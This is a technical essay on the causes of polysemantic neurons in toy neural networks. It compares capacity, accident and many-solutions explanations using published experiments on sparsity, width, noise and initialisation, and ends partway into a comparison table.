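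The table gives the expected numbers over that range. The last two columns follow from the number of shared neurons, since each shared neuron carries exactly two features.

| Neurons m | Expected shared neurons | Features that share | Idle neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 512 | 32 | 64 | 288 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 32 | 784 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 16 | 1,800 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 8 | 3,844 |

In the top row, the layer has exactly one neuron for each feature, but half the features share a neuron with another feature and a quarter of the neurons are idle. In the bottom row, there are 16 neurons for every feature and thousands are idle, but a typical network still has a few shared neurons. If collisions are roughly independent, about one network in 50 at this width would have none.

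These networks are good evidence that features can share neurons even when neurons aren't scarce, since 3,844 neurons were idle alongside the shared ones. The same simple argument predicts both the number of shared neurons and how that number falls with width. The networks test the dependence on m better than the dependence on n, because n was 256 throughout. The n² comes from counting pairs, which is hard to doubt in this model, but a second value of n would have been an easy check.

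On this argument, a layer needs about n² neurons before its n features are likely to avoid sharing any. For 256 features that is 65,536 neurons, and about one network in five would still have a shared neuron. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate another network's activity into individual features. The proof also assumes at least n² neurons. With that many, each feature very probably has its own neuron that already matches it unusually well at the random start, and training can build on this match. The proof shows that n² neurons are enough in that setting, but not that they are necessary.

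### Noise instead of a penalty

Few people train networks with an L1 penalty on their activity, which is an objection to the accident view. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledged this, and said that the penalty isn't the main reason neurons are special in modern networks. They chose it because it makes the competition between neurons easy to study. The accident view would apply much more widely if something more common could produce the same competition.

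*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause, neural noise, meaning random disturbances to the hidden values. Independent normal noise of equal strength on every neuron is the same in all directions, so it can't favour the axes. To favour concentrated features, noise must be less prone to extreme values than a normal distribution, with a kurtosis κ below 3 (negative excess kurtosis).

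To see why, add independent noise εₖ with mean zero and variance σ² to each neuron. Reading out a feature with direction w picks up the noise

ν = Σₖ wₖεₖ.

If w has length 1, the variance of ν is σ² however the weights are distributed. One neuron with weight 1 and 100 neurons with weight 0.1 pick up equally strong noise on average. A linear readout with squared error would therefore have no reason to prefer either. But the kurtosis of ν is

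3 + (κ − 3) Σₖ wₖ⁴,

and this does depend on the distribution of the weights. The sum of fourth powers is 1 for a feature on one neuron and 1/r for a feature spread evenly over r neurons. Spreading a feature out averages many disturbances together, which makes the total look more and more like normal noise. If each disturbance is less extreme than normal noise, this averaging makes large errors more likely, and the feature does better on a single neuron.

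The shape of the noise matters because of the ReLU on the output. Suppose feature j is inactive and its raw readout without noise is −0.1, because of a small negative overlap with the active feature or, in a model with biases, a negative output bias. The correct output is zero, so noise causes an error only when it is larger than 0.1. Let the noise on each neuron be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. This distribution has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible.

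| Feature j's direction | Kurtosis of its readout noise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Spread evenly over two neurons | 2 | 0.00043 |
| Spread evenly over very many neurons | 3 | 0.00075 |

When a feature is on one neuron, noise can raise the readout to zero but never above it. When the feature is spread over two neurons, the noise on both is positive a quarter of the time and adds up to 0.141, so the readout sometimes rises above zero. Over very many neurons, the total noise is close to normally distributed and is sometimes much larger than 0.1.

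When the noise has negative excess kurtosis, this effect also concentrates the feature in one neuron. To a first approximation, the loss falls as the sum of the weights' fourth powers grows. The slope of wₖ⁴ is 4wₖ³, so a weight twice as large as another is pushed up eight times as strongly. Large weights grow at the expense of small ones, as they do with an L1 penalty, and chance again decides which neuron gets the feature. If the noise is more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the sign reverses, and spreading the feature across neurons gives a lower loss.

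The preference for concentrated features depends on the raw readout being below zero. At exactly zero, symmetric noise causes an average squared error of σ²/2 whether or not the feature is concentrated, and above zero the preference reverses. In a model without biases, negative readouts have to come from overlaps between features, and most of these can't be very negative. For n directions of length 1, the average inner product between pairs can't be below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.004 for 256 features. The pressure to concentrate may therefore be quite weak unless the model has output biases or the noise is also small.

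Noise also changes how a benign collision affects the error. Suppose two features are on separate neurons, at right angles, and only one is active. The inactive feature's readout is then zero plus noise, and the ReLU passes the noise half the time. If the two features share a neuron with opposite signs, the inactive feature's readout is close to −1, and ordinary noise never brings it above zero. With σ = 0.1, sharing lowers the average squared error on such an input by 0.005. In this version of the model, features still end up on their neurons by chance, but sharing is slightly better than separation, so the result isn't purely an accident.

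The general idea doesn't depend on opposite signs or negative hidden values either. Lecomte and colleagues point out that two features could share a neuron harmlessly if they never occurred in the same context and the network used the context to tell them apart. For example, a neuron might respond to both a programming term and a cooking term, while other neurons indicate whether the text is code or a recipe.

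### Splitting a shared neuron

If sharing comes from the path that training happened to take, it may be possible to undo it without the enormous width that the n² rule requires. Lecomte and colleagues suggested copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies to keep the network's output the same, and adding a little noise to the incoming weights. They hoped, but did not show, that more training would then leave each copy with one of the two features.

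In the toy model, copying a shared neuron, adding noise and training further should separate its two features about half the time. The features have opposite signs on both copies, so their inner product stays negative and neither pushes the other away. Each feature settles on whichever copy the noise favours. If the noise is independent, the features settle on different copies with probability 1/2. Otherwise, they end up on the same copy and the other goes idle. Repeating the procedure on the neurons that are still shared should halve their number each time, so the expected 64 shared neurons in the narrowest layer would fall to about one after six rounds. The extra training should do no better than chance because the loss in this model doesn't favour separating the features.

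## The many-solutions view

Collisions between starting weights explain why a few features share neurons in a layer that has more neurons than features. In 2022, Jermyn and colleagues reported a much larger effect. They trained networks with twice as many neurons as features. In some, nearly every feature had its own neuron, while in others most neurons responded to many features. Both kinds had the same loss, and only the learning rate was set differently.

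### Same loss, different neurons

The data had n = 512 features. Each was zero with probability 63/64 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 features into d = 64 numbers, and the network received only those. It had m = 1,024 ReLU neurons with biases, followed by a linear output layer with its own weights and no biases. The main task was to recover all 512 features from the 64 numbers, with squared error as the loss. Every training batch contained new random examples, so the network couldn't lower its loss by memorising them.

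Networks trained at different learning rates reached indistinguishable losses, or at most slightly lower ones at the higher rates. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, meaning one that scored above 0.999. Five features had two each, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of those responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how these networks computed their answers. The pattern was the same when some features were much more common than others.

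Monosemantic neurons also had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A monosemantic neuron needs a negative bias here because the 512 features are compressed into 64 inputs. Suppose a neuron reads those inputs along the direction that one feature produces. Random directions in 64 dimensions have inner products of about 0.125 in size, and half of them are positive, so without a bias the neuron would also respond to about 255 other features. Those responses would add up to about 25, compared with 1 for its own feature, giving the neuron a score of about 0.04. The largest of the 511 overlaps is typically just under 0.4. A bias of −0.4 would therefore stop the neuron from responding to any other feature active alone, and its score would rise to about 1.

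The bias also makes the network's estimates more accurate. With eight other features active, the false signal on such a neuron is typically about 0.2. Any given feature is absent 63 times out of 64, so a reading of 0.4 comes from the real feature only about one time in twenty, while most readings of 0.8 are real. In the trained networks, features with one monosemantic neuron produced almost no output below a strength of about 0.4. A single ReLU can bend the output line only once. When a feature had two neurons, the second added another bend instead of duplicating the first, which let the output stay near zero for weak readings, rise steeply, and then follow the true value closely above about 0.8.

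### Choosing the solution in advance

If monosemantic neurons have negative biases, starting with negative biases might lead training to produce them. Jermyn and colleagues shifted all the starting biases by −1. At the start of training, the other inputs to a neuron added up to only about 0.125 in size, so every neuron was off and the loss had no gradient. They therefore added weight decay on the biases alone, which slowly shrank them until some neurons turned on. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks solved the original problem, without any penalty.

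With this negative starting bias, every learning rate tested produced a highly monosemantic network, and the loss was the same or slightly lower. For ReLU neurons, the exact starting value didn't matter much as long as it was below about −0.125. For GeLU neurons, the method worked only when the starting bias was in a narrow range around −1.

Starting the biases negative gave about as many monosemantic neurons as the more usual method, an L1 penalty on the neurons' activity, did at its best strength, and the reconstruction error was lower. Strengthening the L1 penalty leaves fewer neurons shared between features but makes the reconstruction worse. With negative biases, the rate of decay needs tuning. If the biases decay too fast, they pass through the useful range before the network has learned most features, and if they decay too slowly, training takes a long time.

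How the methods differ matters more for the many-solutions view than which one worked better. An L1 penalty changes which solutions are best. Changing the starting bias doesn't alter the final loss function, only which solution training reaches, so its success is direct evidence that solutions of both kinds exist in the same network.

Jermyn and colleagues "weakly" believed that the two kinds of solution lie in separate basins, with no path of equally low loss between them. Their reason was that the number of monosemantic neurons mostly stopped changing once the loss levelled off. If such a path existed, the number should have kept drifting. This evidence is indirect, and they did not report searching for a path.

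It is less clear why high learning rates should favour monosemantic neurons. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) offer a possible reason in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*. Stochastic gradient descent computes each weight update from a few random examples, which makes the updates noisy. When the steps are large, training bounces between the sides of a valley in the loss instead of settling at the bottom, and the noise stays strong. They conjecture that in a ReLU layer this noise favours neurons that are active on as few examples as possible, and they support this with theory for a simpler linear model and with experiments.

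In the 2022 study's data, a neuron that responded to one feature would be active on about 1.6% of inputs, and one that responded to any of 256 features would be active on about 98%. Anything that pushed neurons to be active rarely would therefore also push them to be monosemantic. But Jermyn and colleagues used a different training method, LAMB, with batches of about 8,000 examples, so this explanation may not apply to their results.

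### The neurons that stayed shared

Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons. In the networks with a negative start, exactly 65 neurons had positive biases regardless of the learning rate. These neurons responded to very many features. There were 33 of them with 32 input dimensions and 130 with 128.

Jermyn and colleagues found that the shared neurons raise every output slightly, in proportion to its reading. This correction helps because a feature might be present even when its reading is weak, so the best guess of its value is never exactly zero. The monosemantic neurons can't make the correction because they are off when the reading is weak. The shared neurons' positive biases keep them in the range where a ReLU is linear, so together they multiply the features by a single matrix, which is close to a low-rank version of the identity.

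The inputs have 64 dimensions, so the table's rank can't exceed 64. If the table keeps 64 dimensions at full strength and drops the rest, its diagonal entries must add up to 64 and average 64/512 = 0.125 per feature. The measured slopes were between 0.09 and 0.16.

The researchers did not know why there was always at least one more neuron than the number of dimensions. A likely reason is that the output layer has no biases. For a single input z between −1 and 1, one neuron with a positive bias can compute z + 1, but the output layer cannot subtract the 1. Two neurons that compute 1 + z and 1 − z avoid this problem, because half of their difference is exactly z. In d dimensions, the same cancellation needs at least d + 1 neurons, which matches the counts of 65 and 33 but leaves one of the 130 unexplained.

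None of the three explanations predicts this band. The layer had plenty of neurons, and the band appeared in every network with the negative start and lowered the loss. It is closer to the rotated arrangement in a linear layer.

### When the solutions do not tie

The equal losses depended on the task. When Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with 2,048 neurons to output the absolute value of each feature, again from 64 compressed inputs, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. Even with negative initial biases, training still often ended in a polysemantic network unless the learning rate was high or the biases decayed slowly. The researchers suspected that this task takes longer to learn, so the biases leave the useful range too early.

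In the recovery task, the loss did not favor either kind of solution. In the absolute-value task, the loss favored one kind, but training still got stuck in the other. A polysemantic layer therefore isn't evidence that sharing neurons between features was useful, or even harmless.

The loss function also matters. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), including Jermyn and Schiefer, tried to build networks without superposition by making activity very sparse, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. Individual neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off and four equally common features, A to D, never occur together. Each feature calls for a different next word, and the network has to assign probabilities to the four words knowing only whether the neuron is on.

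If the neuron responds only to A, the network identifies A with certainty but can't distinguish among the other three words. If it responds to A and B, the network can only narrow the word down to two. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct word. The last column below gives the squared error for the same probabilities.

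| The neuron responds to | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.5 |

In Bricken and colleagues' example, which has four features and one neuron, cross-entropy favours sharing the neuron, while squared error gives an exact tie. A tie under squared error therefore need not hold under other losses, though the example doesn't show that cross-entropy favours sharing when there are neurons to spare. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and they gave up on that approach.

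### Overlapping codes for logical formulas

A second line of evidence comes from networks that learn logic. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output. Each input was 0 (false) or 1 (true). The researchers sorted the inputs into eight random pairs, called clauses, and the correct answer was "true" if both inputs in at least one clause were true.

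Eight neurons are enough for a perfect solution. For a clause with inputs x₃ and x₁₁, one neuron computes ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1), which is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of these eight neurons, and the other eight are unused.

The trained network instead used several neurons for each clause, and both of the clause's inputs had positive weights to the same ones. The clause of x₃ and x₁₁ used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and another clause used 0, 6, 8 and 14. Four of the eight clauses used neuron 4. Adler and colleagues call this feature channel coding, and the set of neurons is the feature's code. A feature here is whether a whole clause is true, so the network has eight features and 16 neurons. Counting each input as a feature would give 16 features, so there would still be enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

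The network can distinguish clauses because their codes overlap only partly. When x₃ and x₁₁ are both true, all six neurons of their code respond. x₃ and x₄ don't form a clause, and when both are true, they push the same way only on neurons 0 and 4, so the signal is weaker. Neurons with negative output weights help cancel it. Many of these respond when one member of a pair is true without the other, so their activity is evidence against a clause.

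The codes still overlapped when there were far more neurons than clauses. One network had 16 neurons for two clauses of four inputs each. The first clause used neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the second used 1, 2, 3 and 5. The second clause had smaller weights on the two shared neurons, so the codes were more separate than the number of shared neurons implies. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 neurons in its code. Four separate codes would need about 56 neurons, but only about half of the 64 had positive output weights, so many of those must have served more than one clause.

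### Counting the codes

Adler and colleagues suggest that networks often learn overlapping codes because so many such codes exist. If far more arrangements overlap than not, then far more of the local minima probably have overlapping codes too, and gradient descent is likely to settle in one of them. They believe this but say it still needs more evidence or a proof.

For example, suppose two features each use two of four neurons. There are six possible pairs of neurons, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements. The features share no neurons in 6 of these and share one neuron in 24. In the other 6, both features use the same pair, which makes them indistinguishable. Among the usable arrangements, overlapping codes outnumber separate ones by four to one.

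| Features | Neurons | Neurons per code | Separate codes | Overlapping codes, all different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 5.2 × 10⁸ | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 8.2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

With eight features, 16 neurons and two neurons per code, there are about 415,000 arrangements with overlapping codes for every one with separate codes. With four neurons per code, which is close to what training produced, separate codes are impossible because they would need 32 neurons.

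The result depends heavily on the size of the codes. If each feature used only one neuron, any two different codes would be separate. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, about 90% of random arrangements of eight two-neuron codes would be separate as well. The hypothesis can therefore explain sharing in wide layers only if training gives features large codes. That seems plausible in these networks, since the loss doesn't reward leaving neurons free, and training can add any neuron that helps with a clause. But the tendency to use many neurons would then explain much of the sharing, leaving less for the counting argument to explain.

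Counting arrangements also ignores that some perform better than others. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares all three of the earlier paper's authors, shows this with a network of eight neurons that had to learn eight clauses of four inputs each. Using one neuron per clause, with each neuron adding up its four inputs and subtracting 3, would again classify every example correctly, but the trained network was right on only 78.7% of test examples.

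The researchers then split each neuron into two, divided its inputs between them to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each clause's inputs together and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random. Both networks had 16 neurons, so the difference comes from how the inputs were grouped. The gains from splitting shrank as the original layer got wider. At least in a narrow layer, training can settle on overlapping codes even when clearly better separate ones are available.

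### Did compression cause the sharing?

The main objection to the 2022 experiment is that its inputs already mixed the features together. A neuron that receives these compressed inputs responds to about half the features unless its bias prevents it. Neurons may therefore share features because the inputs have too few dimensions, rather than because training settled on one of several available solutions. Jermyn and colleagues varied the number of input dimensions, but they report only values from 32 to 128, far below the 512 needed to give each feature its own dimension.

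Part of the argument for many solutions holds even without compression. Suppose the network receives all the features directly and only has to copy them. With a separate decoder, the overlapping pair from the first table copies them as perfectly as one neuron per feature does, and so does any other invertible weight matrix with no negative entries.

The separate basins might depend on compression. Without compression, the weights can move in a straight line from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the overlapping pair while the table stays invertible, so a suitable decoder keeps the loss at zero along the whole path. With compression, a neuron's bias has to change from positive to negative for the neuron to become monosemantic, which may separate the solutions.

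The logic networks are experimental evidence on the same point. Adler and colleagues trained them with inputs supplied directly, rotated by a fixed matrix, or mixed by a random one. Overlapping codes appeared in all three cases, so these networks didn't need compressed inputs to share neurons. However, they did not find the more surprising part of the 2022 result, pairs of networks with equal loss but very different amounts of sharing.

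*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Each example belonged to one of 25 clusters. Of its 60 input numbers, 25 indicated the cluster, 25 were each relevant to a different cluster, and 10 were noise. The network had 4,096 ReLU neurons and had to output a function of the number relevant to the example's cluster. It was given no separate cluster label.

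About 3,880 neurons contributed to the output. Only 16% of these were specialised, with weights close to the two inputs that mattered for one cluster. Of the specialised neurons, 66% were monosemantic by a looser standard than the 0.999 score, with more than half of their squared activity coming from their own cluster. That is about 400 neurons, or 16 per cluster on average. Most of the contributing neurons read from a wider mixture of inputs, even though the layer was very wide and the inputs were not compressed.

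The proportions barely changed between three training runs with different random starts, but they changed a lot with the activation function. With GELU, only about 430 neurons contributed, but 78% of them were specialised. The balance between the two kinds of neuron therefore seems to depend consistently on the training setup, as it also seemed to when Jermyn and colleagues changed the learning rate.

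A second experiment had 50 clusters and only 40 inputs, so the directions for different clusters had to overlap, but neuron sharing didn't increase. With ReLU neurons, 22% of the contributing neurons were specialised, and more than 99% of those were monosemantic. Other details of the data changed too, and only one cluster was ever present at a time, which makes the overlap much less harmful than it would be with eight features present at once. Still, the experiment shows that compressed inputs don't always lead to shared neurons.

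Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved a result that bears on the counting hypothesis, for a ReLU network with extremely small starting weights trained on a simplified version of the task. Early in training, each neuron turns towards a single cluster, which is determined by the neuron's random starting direction. Directions that mix several clusters can also be resting points, but they are unstable, so even a tiny change in direction sends the neuron towards one cluster. The network therefore almost never ends this phase in a mixed arrangement, however many such arrangements there are.

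The theorem covers only the early phase of training. It also describes only the neurons' weights, and a specialised neuron can still respond to other clusters. But it shows that the size of the starting weights is another setting that may determine which solution training reaches. It also shows that we can't predict where training goes by counting the possible arrangements unless we know which of them are stable.

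## What sparsity and width do under each view

In a toy model, it is easy to vary how often features are active and how many neurons a layer has. The three explanations differ on what effect each change should have. The results on activity seem to contradict each other. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that rarer features share neurons more, both in the network with ten features and five neurons and in the absolute-value network. The same year, Jermyn and colleagues found single-feature neurons in their networks only when features were fairly rare.

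### Opposite effects of sparsity

Both groups trained networks to output absolute values, so that task gives the closest comparison. Elhage and colleagues used 40 neurons for 100 features, and at p = 0.01 many of the neurons carried several features. Jermyn and colleagues used 2,048 neurons for 512 features at p = 1/64 (about 0.016), and their networks with more single-feature neurons had lower losses. Features were almost equally rare in the two experiments, but the number of neurons per feature was very different. An exact absolute value takes two neurons per feature, so the first network had a fifth of the neurons it needed, while the second group's networks had twice as many as they needed.

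Jermyn and colleagues measured the effect of activity on their main task, in which 1,024 neurons recover 512 features from 64 compressed inputs. They started all the biases near −1, trained networks at many values of p, and repeated the sweep at four rates of bias decay.

When a neuron reads the 64 inputs along one feature's direction, every other active feature adds a false signal. If feature strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the compression is random, the typical (root-mean-square) false signal is √(np/3d), so it grows with p.

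| Activity p | Active features np | np relative to d | Typical false signal | Single-feature neurons in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 2 | d/32 | 0.10 | many, if the biases decay slowly |
| 1/64 | 8 | d/8 | 0.20 | many |
| 1/32 | 16 | d/4 | 0.29 | the most; the decline starts here |
| 1/8 | 64 | d | 0.58 | near the point where most features lose their own neuron |
| 1/4 | 128 | 2d | 0.82 | almost none |

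With 16 features active, a reading above 0.5 is about twelve times as likely when the neuron's feature is present as when it is absent. With 128 active, it is only about twice as likely. A dedicated neuron's reading is then such weak evidence that the network does better to rely on the band of shared neurons that raises every output slightly. This is probably why shared neurons take over, although Jermyn and colleagues did not work out the algorithm in their dense networks. As p rose, they saw heavily shared neurons become more numerous and more active, with no sign of a sharp transition.

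Jermyn and colleagues based their explanation on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a shorter list of mixtures. Exact recovery requires d to be at least of order np log(1/p). They treated the logarithm as roughly 1, which puts the boundary near np = d. If we keep the logarithm and set the unknown constant to 1, the boundary moves to p = 0.04. This is close to where the decline began, but the agreement may be a coincidence.

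Compressed sensing also assumes a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of its input, and a layer of neurons can't search. Shi and colleagues give a much stricter limit, in which a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as k² to work for every combination of k active features. For 16 active features, this is about 256 dimensions before constants and logarithms. The networks worked with 64 because they used a ReLU and only needed to be accurate on average. The bound of Ivanitskiy and colleagues fits better, since it covers random combinations and a readout that works like these single-feature neurons. It allows on the order of d/log n active features, which is about 10 here.

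*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* gives a compatible limit for sparse autoencoders. Its theorem requires each neuron to be active on a fraction of inputs far below d/n. A neuron that represents one feature is usually active at least about as often as the feature, which has frequency p, so np must be well below d.

#### Where the scarcity is

In both experiments, overlap between features caused less error when the features were rarer. Elhage and colleagues' networks received features as separate inputs but had too few neurons to give each feature its own, so making features rarer led them to share neurons. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, a fixed matrix had already mixed the features in the inputs, and there were enough neurons to give each feature one. Making features rarer there let a single neuron pick its feature out of the mixture.

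When a feature had a single trained neuron, that neuron gave almost no output until the feature's strength reached about 0.4 at p = 1/64. At p = 1/256, this threshold fell to about 0.3, and the outputs for strong features came closer to the true values. For features with two neurons, the second bend in the output line moved from about 0.8 to about 0.6. Each neuron could represent more of its feature's range because there was less interference to filter out.

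Sparsity made these solutions possible but did not guarantee that training would find them. All the networks in the activity sweep started with negative biases. At p = 1/64, networks with an ordinary start still had many shared neurons when the learning rate was low. The sweep therefore measures what training can reach from a helpful start at each activity, which is closest to what the many-solutions view is about.

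In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) strengthened the theory for when dimensions are scarce by proving upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss of networks with power activation functions. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse, and they support Elhage and colleagues' finding that superposition is worthwhile in that case.

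Dense features can also share a hidden dimension in a model without biases. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation that Tom McGrath published as a comment on *Toy Models of Superposition*, for two features and one hidden dimension. When both features are important and usually active, their weights can end up with the same sign, at 0.707 each. The output for each feature is then the average of the two. If both are always active and uniform between 0 and 1, the summed squared error is 1/12, compared with 1/3 if the network represents one feature and outputs zero for the other. An output bias removes this advantage, because the network can then output a constant for the missing feature, which also reduces the error to 1/12.

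So far, the accident view predicts little about the effect of activity. Its formula, n²/(4m), does not contain p because the underlying model never has two features active at once.

### Why very rare features did worse

The number of single-feature neurons fell again below p = 1/32, which should not happen if rarity makes features easier to separate. Jermyn and colleagues attributed the fall to their training schedule.

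The starting biases decay at a fixed rate per training step, but a rare feature appears in fewer examples per step, so the network takes longer to learn it. Suppose learning a feature takes a fixed number of appearances. Halving p then doubles the number of steps needed. If the biases have decayed from −1 to −0.5 by the time the network learns features with a given p, they will have reached −0.25 by the time it learns features half as common. By then many neurons may have lost the negative bias that leads them to specialise.

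Rarer features need a less negative starting bias, but the difference is too small to offset the reduction in the bias that remains. In separate runs at five activities from 1/16 to 1/256, Jermyn and colleagues found that the method worked when the starting bias was below about −√p. Halving p reduces the size of the required bias by only about 30%, while it halves the remaining bias in the example above and removes a larger share of it with each further halving.

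Two results support their explanation. The training curves show that the biases decayed further before the loss began to fall when features were rarer, and slowing the decay increased the number of single-feature neurons at low p. The researchers expected even slower decay and longer training to make the number uniformly high, but did not run the sweep far enough to show it. The runs at five values of p, including 1/256, are encouraging because they ended with between 0.6 and 1 single-feature neurons per feature when the biases started sufficiently negative.

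A similar delay appeared when features differed in frequency, with the most common of the 512 occurring about 950 times as often as the rarest. The number of single-feature neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the network was still learning the rarest features, which contribute very little to the loss. Experiments that stop training once the loss is flat may therefore undercount single-feature neurons, particularly when the data is sparse.

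### Two predictions about width

On the capacity view, features share neurons only because there are too few neurons, so sharing should stop once the width reaches m = n and every feature can have its own neuron.

The accident view predicts no such end point, since the number of shared neurons falls only as 1/m and a few remain until m is around n². *Incidental polysemanticity* notes that using as many neurons as features is an expensive but feasible way to remove ordinary superposition, while using the square of that number is much less realistic.

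For 512 features, the capacity view predicts no shared neurons when m is 512 or more. The accident formula gives 128 shared neurons at m = 512 and 64 at m = 1,024. Jermyn and colleagues counted 65 at m = 1,024 with a negative start, but the match with the formula is a coincidence. Their count changed with the number of input dimensions, which the formula doesn't include, and each of those neurons responded to far more than two features.

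### The width sweep

Jermyn and colleagues trained the recovery network at widths from 16 neurons to well above 512, with either ordinary or negative starting biases. The loss fell as the layer got wider until there were about as many neurons as features, then barely improved. The number of single-feature neurons kept increasing beyond that point, even in the largest networks.

The fraction of neurons in the layer that represented a single feature peaked at m = n. This could mean that most features were already adequately represented at that width, but the researchers suspected that longer training would have raised the fraction in the widest networks.

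Networks with 16 to 128 neurons reached the same final loss from either set of starting biases. At 256 neurons and above, the networks that started with negative biases had more single-feature neurons than the others. Their losses were slightly higher at 256, 384 and 512 neurons, and lower above 512.

Jermyn and colleagues offered a "weakly-held" explanation of this pattern in terms of capacity. They suggested that using one or more neurons per feature is the natural solution to this task when there are enough neurons, and that features share neurons when there are too few. The change of sign near m = n is good evidence for this. It is better evidence than the number of single-feature neurons because it compares the losses of two kinds of network at the same width.

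But this reading explains only which solution is better, not which one training finds, and two results don't fit a sharp switch at m = n. Above 512 neurons, the networks with ordinary starting biases had enough neurons for every feature and would have had a lower loss with less sharing, yet training left more of their neurons shared. Negative starting biases made a large fraction of neurons respond to single features even when m was below n, with little or no increase in loss.

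The sweep doesn't test the accident view's 1/m curve, because it counts single-feature neurons rather than features that share a neuron. That count can rise without any drop in sharing. This happens when a feature gains a second neuron, as some did when neurons were plentiful. The networks could also gain single-feature neurons while keeping the same group of shared ones.

The logic networks of Adler and colleagues are a clearer counterexample to the idea that neuron sharing ends completely at m = n, because they learned overlapping codes despite having more neurons than features. Their codes used many neurons per feature, so this sharing doesn't follow the collision formula either.

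#### Wider layers with the same number of weights

Wider layers take more compute to run. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss considerably. Kong and colleagues had more success on logical formulas by splitting each neuron into α new ones.

Their analysis shows why splitting neurons can reduce sharing much faster than 1/m. Two clauses with four inputs each can collide on a neuron only if it receives all eight inputs. If each neuron is randomly split into two, a new neuron keeps each input with probability about 1/2, so it keeps all eight with probability about 1/256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. For clauses of k inputs, splitting each neuron into α neurons reduces expected collisions by a factor of about α^(2k−1).

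The same split can also break up a clause. Splitting eight neurons gives 16, and each keeps all four inputs of a given clause with probability 1/16. On average, only one neuron can still detect the whole clause, and by chance there may be none. This may partly explain why random splits helped less than splits that kept clauses together. A larger layer is more likely to keep at least one neuron that can detect the whole clause.

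The difference from Jermyn and colleagues' result probably comes from the inputs. Each logical clause depends on only four inputs, so a neuron can lose its connections to the others without harm. In the recovery task, the compression spreads every feature over all 64 inputs, so each missing connection makes recovery less reliable.

Kong and colleagues also varied the number of clauses. With eight neurons, the accuracy gain from splitting grew up to about 16 clauses, then levelled off. The gains also persisted when clauses and neurons increased together. This fits the capacity view, in which the ratio of features to neurons matters more than either number alone. But they measured the gains in accuracy, and removing connections is a different intervention from training a wider layer.

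### Why n² appears in the autoencoder theorem

The 2025 proof in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* finds a well-matched neuron for each feature at random initialization. It randomly divides the m neurons into n groups, one per feature, then picks the neuron in each group that best matches that group's feature.

If matches are scaled so that the match between a random neuron and a random feature follows a standard normal distribution, the best of m/n neurons has a match of about √(2 log(m/n)). That neuron will also match some other features by chance, and the proof bounds the largest of these unwanted matches by about √(4 log n).

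For n = 256 and m = n², or 65,536 neurons, the wanted match is about 3.3 and the bound on unwanted matches is 4.7. The wanted match reaches 4.7 only when m is about n³, or 17 million. So n² neurons are enough to give each feature a good neuron of its own, but m must be well above n³ before the proof guarantees that the neuron matches that feature more strongly than any other.

Counting collisions also leads to n², but by a different argument. Each feature is matched to the best neuron in the whole layer, so any two features may match the same one. This is the birthday problem, in which a group needs surprisingly few people before two are likely to share a birthday. The autoencoder proof avoids collisions by giving each feature a separate group of neurons. It assumes n² neurons to make it almost certain that every group contains a good match, though for large n a smaller power of n would be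 enough for that step. In both arguments, spare neurons give each feature a better chance of having a neuron to itself, but the matching exponents aren't independent confirmation of an n² law.

In simulations, far fewer neurons were enough than the theorem's formula suggests. One set of simulations had 384 features in 100 dimensions, with three features active on each input and neurons active 1% of the time. Taken literally, the formula gives a width of more than a million neurons for this case, but the simulated networks recovered the features with at most 1,152, three times the number of features.

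The proof treats neurons as if they learned independently. In a real network, once one neuron has learned a feature, the output already contains it, so the remaining error no longer trains other neurons to represent it, and they learn something else. Lecomte and colleagues' count also assumes that which neuron learns a feature is nearly independent of where the other features are learned. Their experiments matched the count, so the approximation was good in their model, but the n² estimate may be far too pessimistic for networks where what one neuron learns affects what the others learn.

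### Predictions side by side

"Sharing" in the table means that one neuron carries several features. The capacity column assumes that a shortage of neurons is the only cause.

| Change | Capacity view | Accident view | Many-solutions view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features become rarer, m below n | More sharing. **Tested** | No prediction | Depends on the training setup. **Not tested** |
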